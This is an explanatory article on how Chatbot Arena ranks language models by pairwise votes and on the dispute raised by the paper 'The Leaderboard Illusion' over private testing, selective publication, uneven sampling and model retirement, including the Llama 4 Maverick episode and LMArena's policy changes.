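# "The Leaderboard Illusion" and the dispute over Chatbot Arena's AI rankings

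## How Chatbot Arena ranks models, and the doubts before April 2025

Chatbot Arena is a public website that ranks AI chatbots by popular vote. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed systems and picks the better answer. The site uses millions of these choices to rank large language models, the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and two other Californian universities opened the site in spring 2023 under the name LMSYS. Its operators later called themselves LMArena, and the company that grew out of the project is now called Arena.

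At the end of April 2025, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that private testing, selective publication of scores and unequal access to the votes had distorted Chatbot Arena's ranking in favour of a few large firms. The researchers came from several universities and Cohere, an AI company with its own models in the ranking. LMArena disputed much of the criticism and changed some of its rules. The dispute depends on how votes become scores, so this section explains the method first. Users had been finding reasons to distrust the ranking for a year before the paper appeared.

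### Battles

Each comparison on Chatbot Arena is called a battle. The visitor writes the questions, which can be about anything, and the platform picks two models to answer side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation for as long as they like, then vote using one of four buttons. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) lists these as A is better, B is better, tie, and both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

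The founders explained their reasons for this design in *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, March 2024). Most tests of language models at the time used fixed sets of questions with known answers. Such questions leak into training data, and they have little to do with the open-ended requests that people actually make. The founders wanted fresh questions from real users, and they asked users to choose between two answers because thousands of strangers would not agree on a marking scheme. By January 2024 they had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people on more than 50 models. Some 77% of the conversations were in English, and conversations averaged 1.3 turns, so most votes compared just one answer from each model. To keep the voting blind, the operators discarded any conversation that named a model or its maker.

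### From votes to a score

Simply counting wins would punish a model that happened to meet strong opponents. Chatbot Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that statisticians also apply to sports. It gives each competitor i a positive number π_i, its strength, and supposes that

P(i beats j) = π_i / (π_i + π_j)

A model of strength 4 should beat a model of strength 3 in four battles out of seven, or 57%. The operators work backwards from the wins and losses, using a computer to find the strengths that would have made those results most probable. Only the ratios between strengths matter, because doubling every strength leaves every probability unchanged.

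The published Arena score is the logarithm of this strength, stretched onto the scale of the Elo ratings that chess players use, where 400 points stand for odds of ten to one. (The site used Elo's own method at first, and many people still call the scores "Elo".) On that scale the expected win rate depends only on the gap D between two scores:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Rating differences that look large in a table can be hard to notice in use. A model with a 50-point lead is expected to win 1/(1 + 10^(−50/400)), or about 57%, of its battles against the lower-rated model, leaving ties aside. That is a ratio of about 4 wins to 3 losses. A 100-point lead raises the expected win rate to 64%.

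The platform shows some pairs of models more often than others. Chiang and colleagues described a rule that favours the pairs that would most reduce the remaining uncertainty. They then weighted the votes to correct the imbalance, so that pairs with many battles do not dominate the result.

Singh and colleagues single out three conditions that must hold for the scores to mean what they appear to mean. The first is unbiased sampling, which requires the battles that count towards a score to be a fair sample of the model's performance, since leaving out poor results would raise the score. The second is transitivity. If A tends to beat B, and B tends to beat C, then A must tend to beat C, and under the formula two gaps of 50 points add up to one of 100. Human preferences may instead form a cycle when models have different strengths, such as code, poetry and small talk. A could tend to beat B,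 B to beat C and C to beat A, which a single score per model can't describe. Finally, the comparisons must form one connected network. If an old group of models were never compared with a newer group, even through a chain of common opponents, the votes couldn't show how the two groups compare.

Chiang and colleagues knew that the formula is a simplification. They pointed to a standard statistical result that the estimates still settle down predictably as votes accumulate, even where the formula does not match the true win rates, provided that one computes the margins of error with a robust method. This protects the margins of error from that mismatch, but it does not correct for a biased sample of battles.

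Those margins appear in the table as confidence intervals, usually at the 95% level. If the site repeatedly collected new batches of votes of the same size, from the same kind of visitors, about 95% of the intervals it computed would contain the score that an unlimited number of such votes would produce. For a model with 8,000 votes, roughly the average in early 2024, the margin due to chance is about eight points either way against evenly matched opponents. With a quarter as many votes, the margin would double. The interval accounts only for chance, so it doesn't widen if the voters have unusual tastes or if someone chose which results to publish.

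A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose whole confidence interval lies above its own, so several models often share a place. Chiang and colleagues chose this rule so that, with high probability, no model ranks below its true place. The rule is more likely to rank a model too high, which can happen to a new model with few votes and a wide interval.

### Why companies cared

By 2024, AI companies were using the leaderboard to promote their products. Latent Space's *In the Arena*, a podcast interview with the project's two leaders, described Arena scores as often cited more than scores on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam that had long been the standard test. Google mentioned its lead on the leaderboard during a product keynote that August. A day later, OpenAI retook first place with a new version of ChatGPT-4o, which scored 1314, 17 points more than Google's best model, according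 to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI knocks Gemini off the top of chatbot leaderboard* (2024). By the formula above, a model with a 17-point lead is expected to win about 52 battles in 100.

Investors also watched the rankings. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, wrote that people were now judging billions of dollars of investment by these scores. That is an observer's estimate, and nobody has traced a funding round to a specific rank. But a place at the top clearly had commercial value, so companies had good reason to prepare for it. OpenAI's August model had spent the previous week on the site as "anonymous-chatbot", collecting more than 11,000 votes before the public knew what it was. Users had learned in the spring that models could be launched this way.

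### The gpt2-chatbot mystery

On Sunday 28 April 2024, social media users began discussing an unfamiliar model on Chatbot Arena called "gpt2-chatbot". The name recalled GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, but enthusiastic testers thought its answers were at least as good as GPT-4's. No company had announced it. According to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *Mysterious 'gpt2-chatbot' AI Model Appears Suddenly, Confuses Experts*, visitors could pick it by name in a side-by-side mode, but only for eight queries a day. Willison (2024) published what looked like the model's hidden instructions, which mentioned OpenAI and GPT-4, and guessed that the model was a preview of some "GPT 4.5".

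The model was gone on the Tuesday, Landymore reported in *Mystery Deepens as Super Powerful AI Appears, Then Disappears*. LMSYS confirmed that it let providers test models anonymously, according to The Decoder's *Is OpenAI testing GPT-4.5?* (2024). Willison found that the site had a written policy on the practice, so it was public, though many regular users had evidently never heard of it.

About a week later the model returned as "im-also-a-good-gpt2-chatbot", this time only in random battles. Willison (2024) explained in *gpt2-chatbot confirmed as OpenAI* that an error message had revealed the model's owner by exposing details of OpenAI's platform. On 13 May, the day OpenAI announced GPT-4o, OpenAI employee William Fedus wrote that the mystery model had been a version of GPT-4o. It had reached the highest score on record, according to a report reprinted by Creative Collaboration as *Before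 launching, GPT-4o broke records on chatbot leaderboard under a secret name* (2024).

Nothing in this suggests that the score was wrong. Voters were blind to which models they were judging, and the secret name probably hid this one's identity further, at least once it had moved into random battles. But OpenAI already had the model's results when it launched GPT-4o. Under LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, the provider of an unreleased model received its result privately, so a company whose anonymous entry did badly could withdraw it and say nothing. This possibility got much less attention in May 2024, when most of the talk was about who had made the chatbot, than it did a year later.

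### GPT-4o mini, Claude and style control

The next complaint concerned GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap relative of GPT-4o that OpenAI released publicly in July 2024. It soon ranked above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the strongest model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic. Many people who had used both found this hard to believe. LMSYS first posted a sample of GPT-4o mini's battles online so that doubters could read the answers for themselves. At the end of August it published an analysis, *Does style matter?* (2024), which opened with users' question of why Claude ranked so low "when anecdotal experience suggests otherwise".

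Some suspected that voters were rewarding style. Some models write long answers with headings, bold type and bulleted lists, while others answer in a few plain sentences. To separate the effect of style from that of content, the operators introduced an adjustment called style control, which adds style features to the Bradley–Terry calculation alongside the models. For every battle, they recorded how the two answers differed in length and in the number of headings, bold passages and lists. They measured the difference in length as (length A − length B) / (length A + length B), so a gap of 20 tokens (word fragments) counts heavily between answers of 40 and 20 tokens but hardly at all between answers of 520 and 500. The calculation then estimates the models' strengths and the effect of each style feature together. If a model wins mostly when its answer is the longer one, the calculation credits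 part of its success to length and lowers its score.

Length turned out to matter most by far. Its coefficient was 0.249, against 0.031 or less for each of the formatting features. Put into the formula, one unit of the standardised length difference lifts an even contest to about 56% for the longer answer, which is nearly the effect of a 50-point lead. The ranks moved accordingly:

| Model | Overall, before → after | Hard prompts, before → after |
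|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

By late August, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were tied for sixth place with three other models in the ordinary table, but seven places apart after the adjustment. On hard prompts, the gap was ten places. Formatting seems to have mattered more for GPT-4o mini than the overall coefficients suggest, since controlling for length alone moved it to eighth place and controlling for formatting alone moved it to eleventh.

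The doubters were largely right that length and formatting win votes, but the size of the effect is less clear because LMSYS only observed votes and ran no experiment. An answer that explains its reasoning step by step is longer but may also be better, in which case style control takes away credit the model earned. Layout is arguably part of a good answer too, since a tidy list can be easier to use than a dense paragraph. I would therefore treat the adjusted table as a second opinion rather than the true ranking.

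It was also optional for the time being. The default ranking did not change, and Meta's new model appeared in that ranking the following April.

### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released two models of its Llama 4 family on 5 April 2025. Both were open-weight, meaning that anyone could download and run them. For the larger one, Maverick, Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) cited "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". That score ranked second, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was a notable result for a model that Meta was giving away.

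But Meta had not released that model. People who ran the downloadable Maverick found that it behaved quite differently from the one on the site. Meta had disclosed in the fine print that it entered a separate version "optimized for conversationality", according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025). Willison told The Verge that the score was worthless to him because he could not use the model that had earned it. The researcher Nathan Lambert called the results fake in *Llama 4*, a post in the newsletter Interconnects.

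LMArena responded in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced under the date 8 April. It said Meta's interpretation of the site's policy "did not match what we expect from model providers", and that Meta should have made it clearer that the model had been customised to please human voters. LMArena promised to revise its policies and add the downloadable version to the table. It also released more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles. The Verge pointed out that Meta had broken no explicit rule, and Meta's announcement did contain the word "experimental". The votes were presumably sound too, but most readers of the table thought they were for a different model.

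The released battles showed long, heavily formatted answers full of emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). A reviewer who read them for Beebom's *Meta Under Fire for Manipulating Llama 4 Benchmark* was baffled that voters consistently preferred wordy and often wrong answers, though this was one reader's impression, without a count. With style control switched on, the experimental version fell only from second place to fifth. Either most of its appeal came from something other than length and formatting, or the adjustment missed some of the style that voters liked. The adjustment did not yet cover emojis or tone, which LMArena added later, as its *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes.

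The downloadable version entered the table within days and ranked 32nd on 12 April. The Decoder warned that scores in that region were close together and that an older Qwen 2.5 model ranked above Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the same table. The released Maverick did better on tests that do not depend on voters. The firm Artificial Analysis put it slightly ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on its combined index, and Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks it 15th of the 101 models Epoch AI tracked at the time. It was a respectable model without the chat tuning, and much of the gap between 32nd and second seems to reflect how much Arena voters valued that tuning.

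Meta responded to two separate accusations. On the Arena entry, spokesperson Ashley Gabriel said that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants" and that this one "also performs well on LMArena". Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's generative AI work, responded to a rumour that Meta had trained Llama 4 on the questions in standard tests. He said this was "simply not true" and blamed the models' uneven quality on services that had not yet set them up properly. His denial does not address the Arena entry, because Arena's visitors write their own questions and there is no answer key to train on.

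Mark Zuckerberg was blunter a few weeks later, saying on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that it had been "relatively easy" for his team to tune a Maverick that could be "way at the top", and that the released version had no such tuning. Willison (2025) posted the remarks on 1 May. Zuckerberg offered this as a reason to distrust the benchmark, but he was also describing how a company can climb it. By then, Singh and colleagues had counted 27 private variants that Meta tested before the launch.

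In January 2026, Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results", as quoted in Slashdot's *Results Were Fudged*. He was speaking of benchmarks in general, so the practice may have gone beyond Chatbot Arena. He did not say that Meta had trained on test questions. LeCun was a well-placed colleague of the people who ran the tests, but he probably did not witness them, since he had also said that he had almost nothing to do with the company's language models after the first Llama, as The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* noted.

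## What "The Leaderboard Illusion" found

After gpt2-chatbot and Llama 4, users knew that companies tested unreleased models on Chatbot Arena, but nobody outside the platform knew how many. Singh and colleagues tried to count them, and also measured how often each company's models appeared in battles and how many older models had stopped appearing. They argue that a few large companies had more chances than anyone else to find a high-scoring model and received far more of the data that volunteers produce.

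Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked for Cohere, a Toronto company that sells language models to businesses, or for its non-profit research arm, according to the Canadian news outlet The Logic. The other five came from universities including Princeton, Stanford and MIT, and from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit lab that also has models in the ranking.

Cohere had been entering its models in Chatbot Arena since March 2024. When it submitted its open-weight model Aya Expanse that October, its researchers noticed that the model seemed to appear in fewer battles than proprietary models. They asked the operators about this in November and learned that some providers were testing several private variants at once. In December, LMArena published a policy promising consistent sampling rates, partly, the researchers believe, because of their questions. The researchers kept seeing uneven rates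 and unfamiliar codenames, so they began a systematic study.

The researchers disclose all this in their introduction. Cohere has a stake in the dispute, since it competes in the ranking and limits on private testing would hurt its larger rivals more than Cohere itself. The Decoder also noted that the practices may put Cohere at a particular disadvantage. This stake is a good reason to check the figures, and outsiders can check many of them because part of the work uses LMArena's published tables and the researchers listed every codename they found.

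### Where the numbers come from

The study covers 2 million battles, 243 models and 42 providers. These totals combine four collections of data, which the researchers used for different purposes:

| Collection | Size | Period | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past battles, mostly public | about 2 million battles | April 2023 to January 2025 | Changes in the languages users write in |
| Snapshots of the leaderboard | 14,300 records on 243 models | January 2024 to April 2025 | Data shares and retirement |
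| Questions sent to Cohere's models | 197,217 conversations | November 2024 to April 2025 | Repeated questions |
| Scraped battles | 5,864 battles | January to March 2025 | Private variants and sampling rates |

The best-known findings, on private testing, rest on fewer than 6,000 battles, not 2 million. The researchers had to collect those battles themselves because LMArena removed private variants from the data it released.

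The researchers' script started about 150 battles a day and sent both models a prompt asking who they were and who had trained them. It then sent a question that any model could answer, such as the capital of England, and voted for a tie. Because Chatbot Arena discards such conversations, these votes should not have affected any model's score. The script recorded each model's codename and answer, and the researchers assigned the codename to the company named in the answer.

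### Private variants

| Provider | Private variants, main ranking | Including the vision ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 27 | 43 |
| Google | 10 | 10 |
| Amazon | 7 | 7 |
| Cohere | 4 | 6 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 3 |
| Nvidia | 2 | 2 |
| Alibaba, Reka, StepFun, xAI | 1 each | 1 each |
| Academic laboratories | 0 | 0 |

The vision ranking is a separate table for models that can read images. The study included variants from Cohere, which had never tested privately before. On the day the paper came out, Willison wrote that the scale of the private testing surprised him.

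Asking a model who made it is not fully reliable. Some of LMArena's own experimental systems answered that they were ChatGPT, and the researchers reassigned them by hand. Anyone can also build on Meta's downloadable Llama models, and the result may still call itself Llama. But most of Meta's 27 variants named the company many times, with 73 such answers from "kronus" alone. The evidence is weakest for seven variants called "unicorn-engine", which gave one to four such answers each. Without them, Meta would still have 20 variants, twice as many as Google. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes several of the paper's figures, and counts nine Cohere tests instead of six, but it does not challenge the count for Meta.

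The three-month window probably makes Meta look more unusual than it was. It covers the weeks before the Llama 4 launch, and the researchers say they may have undercounted variants from companies that were not about to release much. They also could not identify the makers of another 14 codenamed models. The evidence against OpenAI is much weaker. Singh and colleagues name it among the main beneficiaries of private testing, but they found fewer variants from OpenAI than from Cohere.

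"The Leaderboard Illusion" suggests that the practice of testing several models at once was older and more widespread than its data could show. On November 14, 2024, a Gemini model from Google took first place. A new ChatGPT-4o replaced it on the 20th, and another Gemini model took the lead a day later. The paper takes this as a sign that Google had been testing several models at once, since no company develops two leading models in a week. That seems likely, though the timing gives little indication of how many.

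"The Leaderboard Illusion" found no academic variants and concludes that only certain providers knew they could run such tests. This is weak evidence on its own, because labs that release few models might have had nothing to test. Cohere had been submitting models for months before it learned that others were testing several at a time, which is stronger evidence. LMArena says the option was open to everyone.

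The researchers could not see the private variants' scores, so they can show that Meta was able to try 27 models and publish the best result, but not that it picked the one with the highest score.

### Sampling rates

Each battle gives a model's maker another vote and often another user's question to learn from. Singh and colleagues report the highest sampling rate that any of each provider's models reached in a day. Google and OpenAI both reached 34%, xAI 22% and Meta 17.9%, but the small company Reka only 3.3%. For comparison, if 50 models shared the battles equally, each would appear in 4% of them, since every battle has two models.

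The peak rates come from single days and small samples. OpenAI's is from 28 February 2025, the day after GPT-4.5's release, when that model appeared in 34 of 100 scraped battles. Google's is from 31 January, when a private variant called "enigma" appeared in 52 of 152. With only 100 battles, a rate of 34% has a margin of error of about nine points either way. Reporting the maximum also tends to give higher figures to companies with many models, because each model is another chance at an unusually high rate. Google had 25 models in the scraped data and Reka had one. "The Leaderboard Illusion" criticises Arena scores for a larger version of this selection problem.

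Still, the gap is too wide for this to explain all of it, and it appears even within a single day. On 19 March the script recorded 151 battles. Three of Meta's private variants, "gaia", "falcon" and "rhea", appeared 27, 16 and 15 times. OLMo 2 32B, a new open model from the Allen Institute, appeared five times. LMArena deliberately showed new and highly ranked models more often, but all four were new, and the Meta variants had no public rank.

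### Who received the data

The researchers estimated each provider's share of the data from the number of battles recorded for each public model in the leaderboard snapshots. OpenAI received 20.4% and Google 19.2%. The 83 open-weight models together accounted for 29.7%, the 41 open-source models for 8.9%, and proprietary models for the remaining 61.4%.

There were also more proprietary models, about 120 of them. Dividing the shares by the number of models, the average proprietary model received about 1.4 times as much data as the average open-weight model and 2.4 times as much as the average open-source one. Those are real differences, but less dramatic than the totals. (LMArena's own figure for open models of both kinds is 40.9%, close to the 38.6% that the paper's two numbers add up to.)

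The data gap between large and small organisations was much wider. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together received 62.8% of the data, 68 times the combined share of the Allen Institute, Stanford, Princeton and Berkeley. Because Meta's models are open-weight, comparing open and closed models understates this gap.

The true gap may well be larger, because the published counts leave out battles with private variants, and Meta had dozens. When Cohere ran three variants instead of one, it collected about three times as many questions. Access also depends on who runs the model. A company that serves its own model to the site sees every question users ask it, while a laboratory whose model runs on someone else's computers can request only 20% of the data from its battles.

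These questions are useful partly because some of them recur. Of the questions sent to Cohere's models in December 2024, 7.3% were sent again word for word in January. A company with a large sample of one month's questions therefore knows something about the next month's. Singh and colleagues object that volunteers contributed the questions to what they understood to be a community project, but a handful of companies got most of the benefit.

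### Retired models

Models also stop receiving data when the platform retires them. LMArena officially listed 47 models as retired, but the researchers found that 205 of the 243 public models averaged 10 battles or fewer between 3 March and 23 April 2025. They call these models "silently deprecated", meaning that the platform had almost stopped showing them without telling their makers.

The 205 models counted as silently retired include those on the official list of retirements. The paper's retirement rates for the three kinds of model add up to 205 only if those models are included. Subtracting them leaves roughly 160 silent retirements, still more than three times the official number.

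"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports that 80% of proprietary models were inactive, compared with 87.8% of open-weight and 89% of open-source models. (The breakdown in the appendix suggests that the last two figures are swapped, but they are nearly equal.) The gap between proprietary and open models is modest. If both had faced the same odds of retirement, chance would still produce a gap of this size about one time in fifteen. The gap looks larger when expressed as the share of models still active, which was about 20% for proprietary models and 11% for open ones. But the researchers did not adjust for age or quality, and it is reasonable to retire old, weak models regardless of who made them.

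The paper's complaint about the written rule for retiring models is easier to accept. LMArena could retire a model after 3,000 votes if its series had two newer members "and/or" if more than three providers offered a better model at the same price or less. Prices change and differ between hosts, and the rule doesn't define a "series", so an outsider can't tell whether a particular retirement followed the rule.

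### How retiring one model can reorder the others

A retired model keeps its old score, which becomes less reliable as the mix of prompts changes. Prompts in languages other than English grew from 23.9% of the total in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, with Russian alone rising from 1% to 15.7% by December 2024. A model that was good at Russian would have gained from this shift only if it was still in battles.

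Singh and colleagues built a simulation to show what could follow. It has four models, A to D, and two types of task. They chose these win rates:

| Pair | First task | Second task |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | A 40%, B 50%, ties 10% | A 50%, B 30%, ties 20% |
| A against C | A 40%, C 60% | A 50%, C 30%, ties 20% |
| A against D | A 60%, D 40% | A 80%, D 20% |
| B against C | B 70%, C 30% | B 60%, C 40% |
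| B against D | B 90%, D 10% | B 20%, D 80% |
| C against D | C 70%, D 30% | C 10%, D 90% |

D does poorly on the first task but easily beats B and C on the second. The simulation runs for 2,000 battles, with most of the first half using the first task and most of the second half using the second. The researchers keep all four models to the end in one version and retire D at the halfway point in the other. They then compute scores for both versions with Chatbot Arena's code.

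When all four models stay, the order is A, B, D, C. If the two tasks are equally common, every pair meets equally often and a tie counts as half a win, A wins 57.5% of its battles, B 55.8%, D 45% and C 41.7%. When D is retired early, the order becomes B, A, C, D. D falls to last place because its score now reflects mostly the task it is bad at. In the second half, B would have lost most of its battles against D, and A would have won most of its own. Without those battles, B moves above A, although neither model has changed.

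This proves that retiring a model can change the order of two models that are still active. It can't show how often that happened on Chatbot Arena, or by how many points, because the researchers picked the win rates. They picked extreme ones, with D going from losing nine battles in ten against B to winning eight in ten. Real models mostly improve or decline together across tasks, and retiring one model among hundreds would matter far less than retiring one among four.

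The correct order is also in some doubt. The researchers treat A, B, D, C as the true ranking because it uses the full history. But someone who cares about the questions users ask now would put D above B, since D wins about 63% of its battles on the second task and B only 40%. Keeping every model active would not fix this, because the old votes would still count.

In a second simulation, the researchers restricted which of seven models could meet, and the formula put four of them in the wrong order. They warn that retiring many models could split Chatbot Arena's network of comparisons in the same way, but they do not show that it has. Testing either effect on the real ranking would require the full record of battles. Singh and colleagues had only the data LMArena released, which excluded private battles, duplicates and suspicious votes.

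### Publication

At the end of the April version, the researchers called the companies' apparent willingness to game the scores "undoubtedly a new low for the AI research field". They also praised the operators' work and suggested that the problems had built up gradually through a series of concessions.

NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, accepted the paper for its 2025 meeting. In the abstract published there, Singh and colleagues give the same numbers as in April but no longer name Meta, Google or OpenAI. They refer to Meta as "one provider" and to Google and OpenAI, the two companies with the most data, as "the top two providers".

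## LMArena's defence, its rule changes and its business

LMArena rejected the charge of favouritism, but promised several changes in the same reply. It mainly argued that private testing is good for everyone, because companies find out which version of a model people prefer and the public then gets the better version. "But this doesn't mean the leaderboard is biased," LMArena wrote in an X post that The Logic quoted. LMArena also put the gain from testing 50 variants at about 11 points, far less than the paper's simulations had suggested.

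### Private testing and who knew about it

Singh and colleagues called the parallel testing of many variants an "unstated policy" for "select providers". LMArena replied that its rules on unreleased models had been online since 1 March 2024, and that any company could submit as many variants as the platform had room for. It argued that larger laboratories tested more because they develop more models. Cohere itself had run nine pre-release tests since January 2025, two to three times as many as laboratories like OpenAI and xAI.

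The claim about the date mostly holds up. The LMSYS (2024) page dated 1 March gives a total of over 800,000 votes, more than three times the total the founders gave that January, so the operators evidently edited it later. But during the gpt2-chatbot episode that spring, Willison found a written policy on anonymous testing, so anyone who looked could learn that companies tested unreleased models.

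Parallel testing was harder to discover. In its reply, LMArena promised that a future version of the policy would "explicitly state" that every provider may test several variants, thereby conceding that the existing version did not. A careful reader might have worked it out, since LMArena published results only for public models, but few seem to have done so. Cohere's researchers learned of the practice only by asking, and its scale surprised Willison even though he had read the policy a year earlier.

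Cohere's nine tests are weaker evidence of equal access than they look. Cohere ran them after learning that private testing was available, and its researchers used private variants as experiments for the paper. The tests show that LMArena gave access to a company that asked, which counts against the idea that private testing was reserved for a select group, but they don't show that university laboratories knew they could ask. Testing capacity was also limited, and LMArena didn't explain in its reply or later policies whose variants have to wait when it runs out.

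The researchers responded in May 2025 with a revised version of the paper, which adds margins of error to an experiment that LMArena had criticised for omitting them. In it, they still call the private testing policy unstated and its beneficiaries "preferred". Both sides have a point, since LMArena gave everyone the same permission to test privately, but laboratories that didn't know about it could hardly benefit.

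### Open models and sampling

LMArena also objected to the claim that open-source models made up only 8.8% of the leaderboard. Its own statistics from 27 April 2025 showed 40.9% for open models. Most of the gap arises because Singh and colleagues use "open-source" only for models with open weights, code and data, and count open-weight models separately. Together, their two categories make up 38.6%, and small differences in dates or methods could explain the remaining 2.3 points. LMArena was right that 8.8% understates the presence of open models. But its larger figure includes Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, so it is weak evidence of how universities and small laboratories fared.

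LMArena did not deny that it sampled some models more often than others. It showed the best models more, whoever had made them, because users wanted to use them. LMArena's *The first Chatbot Arena Leaderboard (May 2023)* adds a second aim, to collect votes on new models quickly. Both aims are sensible for a site that relies on volunteers, who might leave if they kept getting weak models.

The drawback is that a high rank brings more battles, which give the model's maker more data for improving its next model. The two aims also don't fully explain why Meta's private variants appeared so much more often than the equally new OLMo 2 32B. LMArena could see the variants' private scores and may have treated them as leading models, but it did not give this explanation in its reply.

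### The five recommendations

Singh and colleagues sent the operators five recommendations before publishing the paper. They called all five urgent and easy to carry out. The table compares the recommendations with the current rules.

| Recommendation | Current rule | Adopted? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish every tested variant's score, with no retraction | Providers receive private results and may withdraw a variant | No |
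| Cap private variants, for example at three at a time per provider | Several variants allowed, subject to the system's limits | No |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | Arena may retire any model and gives examples of reasons | No |
| Choose pairs that most reduce uncertainty | Usually equal chances for public models, with adjustments | Partly |
| List all removed models | Public list of models retired from battles | Largely |

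The researchers considered the ban on retraction their most important proposal, and Arena has not adopted it. Under Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, nobody can stop the test of a public model once it has begun, and Arena publishes the score whatever it is, but the provider of an unreleased model can withdraw it at any point. Arena's *FAQ* defends the practice on the grounds that AI companies test many variations in private anyway, and that Arena lets the public take part. The public does take part in the voting, but the results stay private.

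Publishing everything would fill the table with models that nobody can use, which was what annoyed people about Llama 4 Maverick. Arena could avoid this with a separate list, or by printing the number of variants a company had tested beside the score of the one it released. The researchers also asked for that number. It would reveal very little about a company's plans and let readers judge how much selection lay behind a score.

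The proposal on retiring models is more debatable. The researchers would retire the lowest-ranked 30% of each group once the scores had settled, to keep open models visible and the network of comparisons connected. But if one group is stronger than another, retiring an equal share of each would remove some good models and keep worse ones. A user who wants help with a question might reasonably prefer LMArena's approach.

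For sampling, the researchers wanted the operators to use the rule that the founders had proposed in 2024:

chance of choosing a pair ∝ √(v/n) − √(v/(n + 1))

Here n is the number of battles between the two models so far, and v measures how much the results vary. The difference is how much one more battle would reduce the uncertainty about the pair. If two pairs have equally variable results, the one with 100 battles is about eight times as likely to come up next as the one with 400. Singh and colleagues saw no sign that the site was using this rule. Arena usually gives models equal chances of being chosen, which is simpler and removes much of the advantage of a famous name. However, this method uses more votes on pairs whose order is already clear, and a company with ten public models still collects ten times as much data as a company with one.

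### What changed in the policy

LMArena made the changes it did make over successive versions of its policy. With the mid-2025 version, it kept two promises from the reply by allowing all providers to test several variants and introducing the public list of retired models from 15 June.

Third, LMArena promised to mark scores based on votes from before a model's release as provisional until 2,000 new votes came in, but only if more than ten models had been in testing at once. The 30 April 2026 version of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* labels any such score preliminary, even if the company tested only one model. The label now disappears after "enough fresh votes" instead of a fixed number. Neither the April nor the current policy specifies whether the older votes then drop out of the calculation.

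In response to the Maverick affair, Arena also set conditions for companies that want a score at launch for a model available only on Arena. They must confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one they will release, and announce publicly that the release will follow within two weeks. If the released model differs, Arena removes the score until it has tested the model again. This rule would have kept Meta's experimental version from holding second place for long. But the written confirmation is required only for these early releases, not when a company tests a variant anonymously and then releases a model through its own service. The policy also does not describe how Arena would detect a difference.

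LMArena's April rules let the provider of a public model choose its system prompt, the hidden instructions that shape the model's answers. A company could have used the prompt to tailor answers to the tastes of Arena's voters. The current rules no longer contain that permission, which is a small improvement.

Both 2026 versions limit private testing by requiring every battle to include at least one public model and at least 20% of battles to involve only public models. This limit is loose, because up to 80% of battles could still include a private variant, in which case unreleased models would write 40% of all answers.

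Arena also says it reweights the votes, as the founders did in 2024, so that scores stay unbiased whatever the sampling rates. If one pair of models meets four times as often as another, each vote on that pair can count a quarter as much. But reweighting can't supply results for two models that never met because Arena had retired one of them, and it doesn't affect which variant a company releases or how much data each company receives.

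The rules have become less precise in two places. The old retirement rule was vague, but it set a minimum of 3,000 votes. Arena now reserves the right to retire models, and may do so when a series has one newer model rather than two. Outsiders can more easily see which models it has retired, but they can't tell whether it applied the same standard to all of them. The April version also said that "new and/or leading public models" might appear more often, while the current version mentions only "adjustments for leaderboard integrity and overall user experience", which could cover almost any change.

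### The promise to release the votes

In its mid-2025 policy, LMArena committed to sharing "100% of the arena vote data used for the public leaderboard" from 1 July 2025. The commitment, which would have answered many of the critics, covered the models' identities and the votes, so that anyone could reproduce the ranking. LMArena promised to share only a portion of users' questions and the models' answers.

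That commitment is missing from both 2026 versions. Arena now promises "a fraction of the data", and its FAQ offers researchers "a portion" of the voting data. When LMArena announced new funding in January 2026, it reported 50 million votes and 145,000 openly available battles since the previous May. The open battles equal about 0.3% of the votes, but the votes cover images, video and web development as well as text, and the 145,000 may leave out releases that contain only votes. The new wording doesn't prove that Arena has stopped publishing the full record for any one table.

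Arena still says that anyone can audit the leaderboard with the public data and its published code. With a fair sample of the votes, an outsider could check the method and recover approximate scores, but could not confirm the exact ranks of models a few points apart or be sure that the sample was fair.

In 2025, the provider of an unreleased model could get the model's score and up to 20% of the votes. That limit is also no longer stated, and Arena now shares "conversation data" with such providers. The change may only be looser wording, but unequal access to data was one of the paper's main complaints.

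Changes to the scoring have been easier to follow since July 2025, when the operators began logging them in Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. In autumn 2026, for example, Arena redefined its measure of how reliably models use a computer's command line. It published the new definition and acknowledged that many models had moved on the leaderboard as a result.

### From research project to company

According to the research firm Sacra, LMArena's operators founded a company in April 2025, the month the paper came out. In its announcement, LMArena admitted that it had not "fully worked out the business model", but expected AI companies to want neutral evaluations that would speed up their work. It pledged that the leaderboard would never be biased towards or against any provider.

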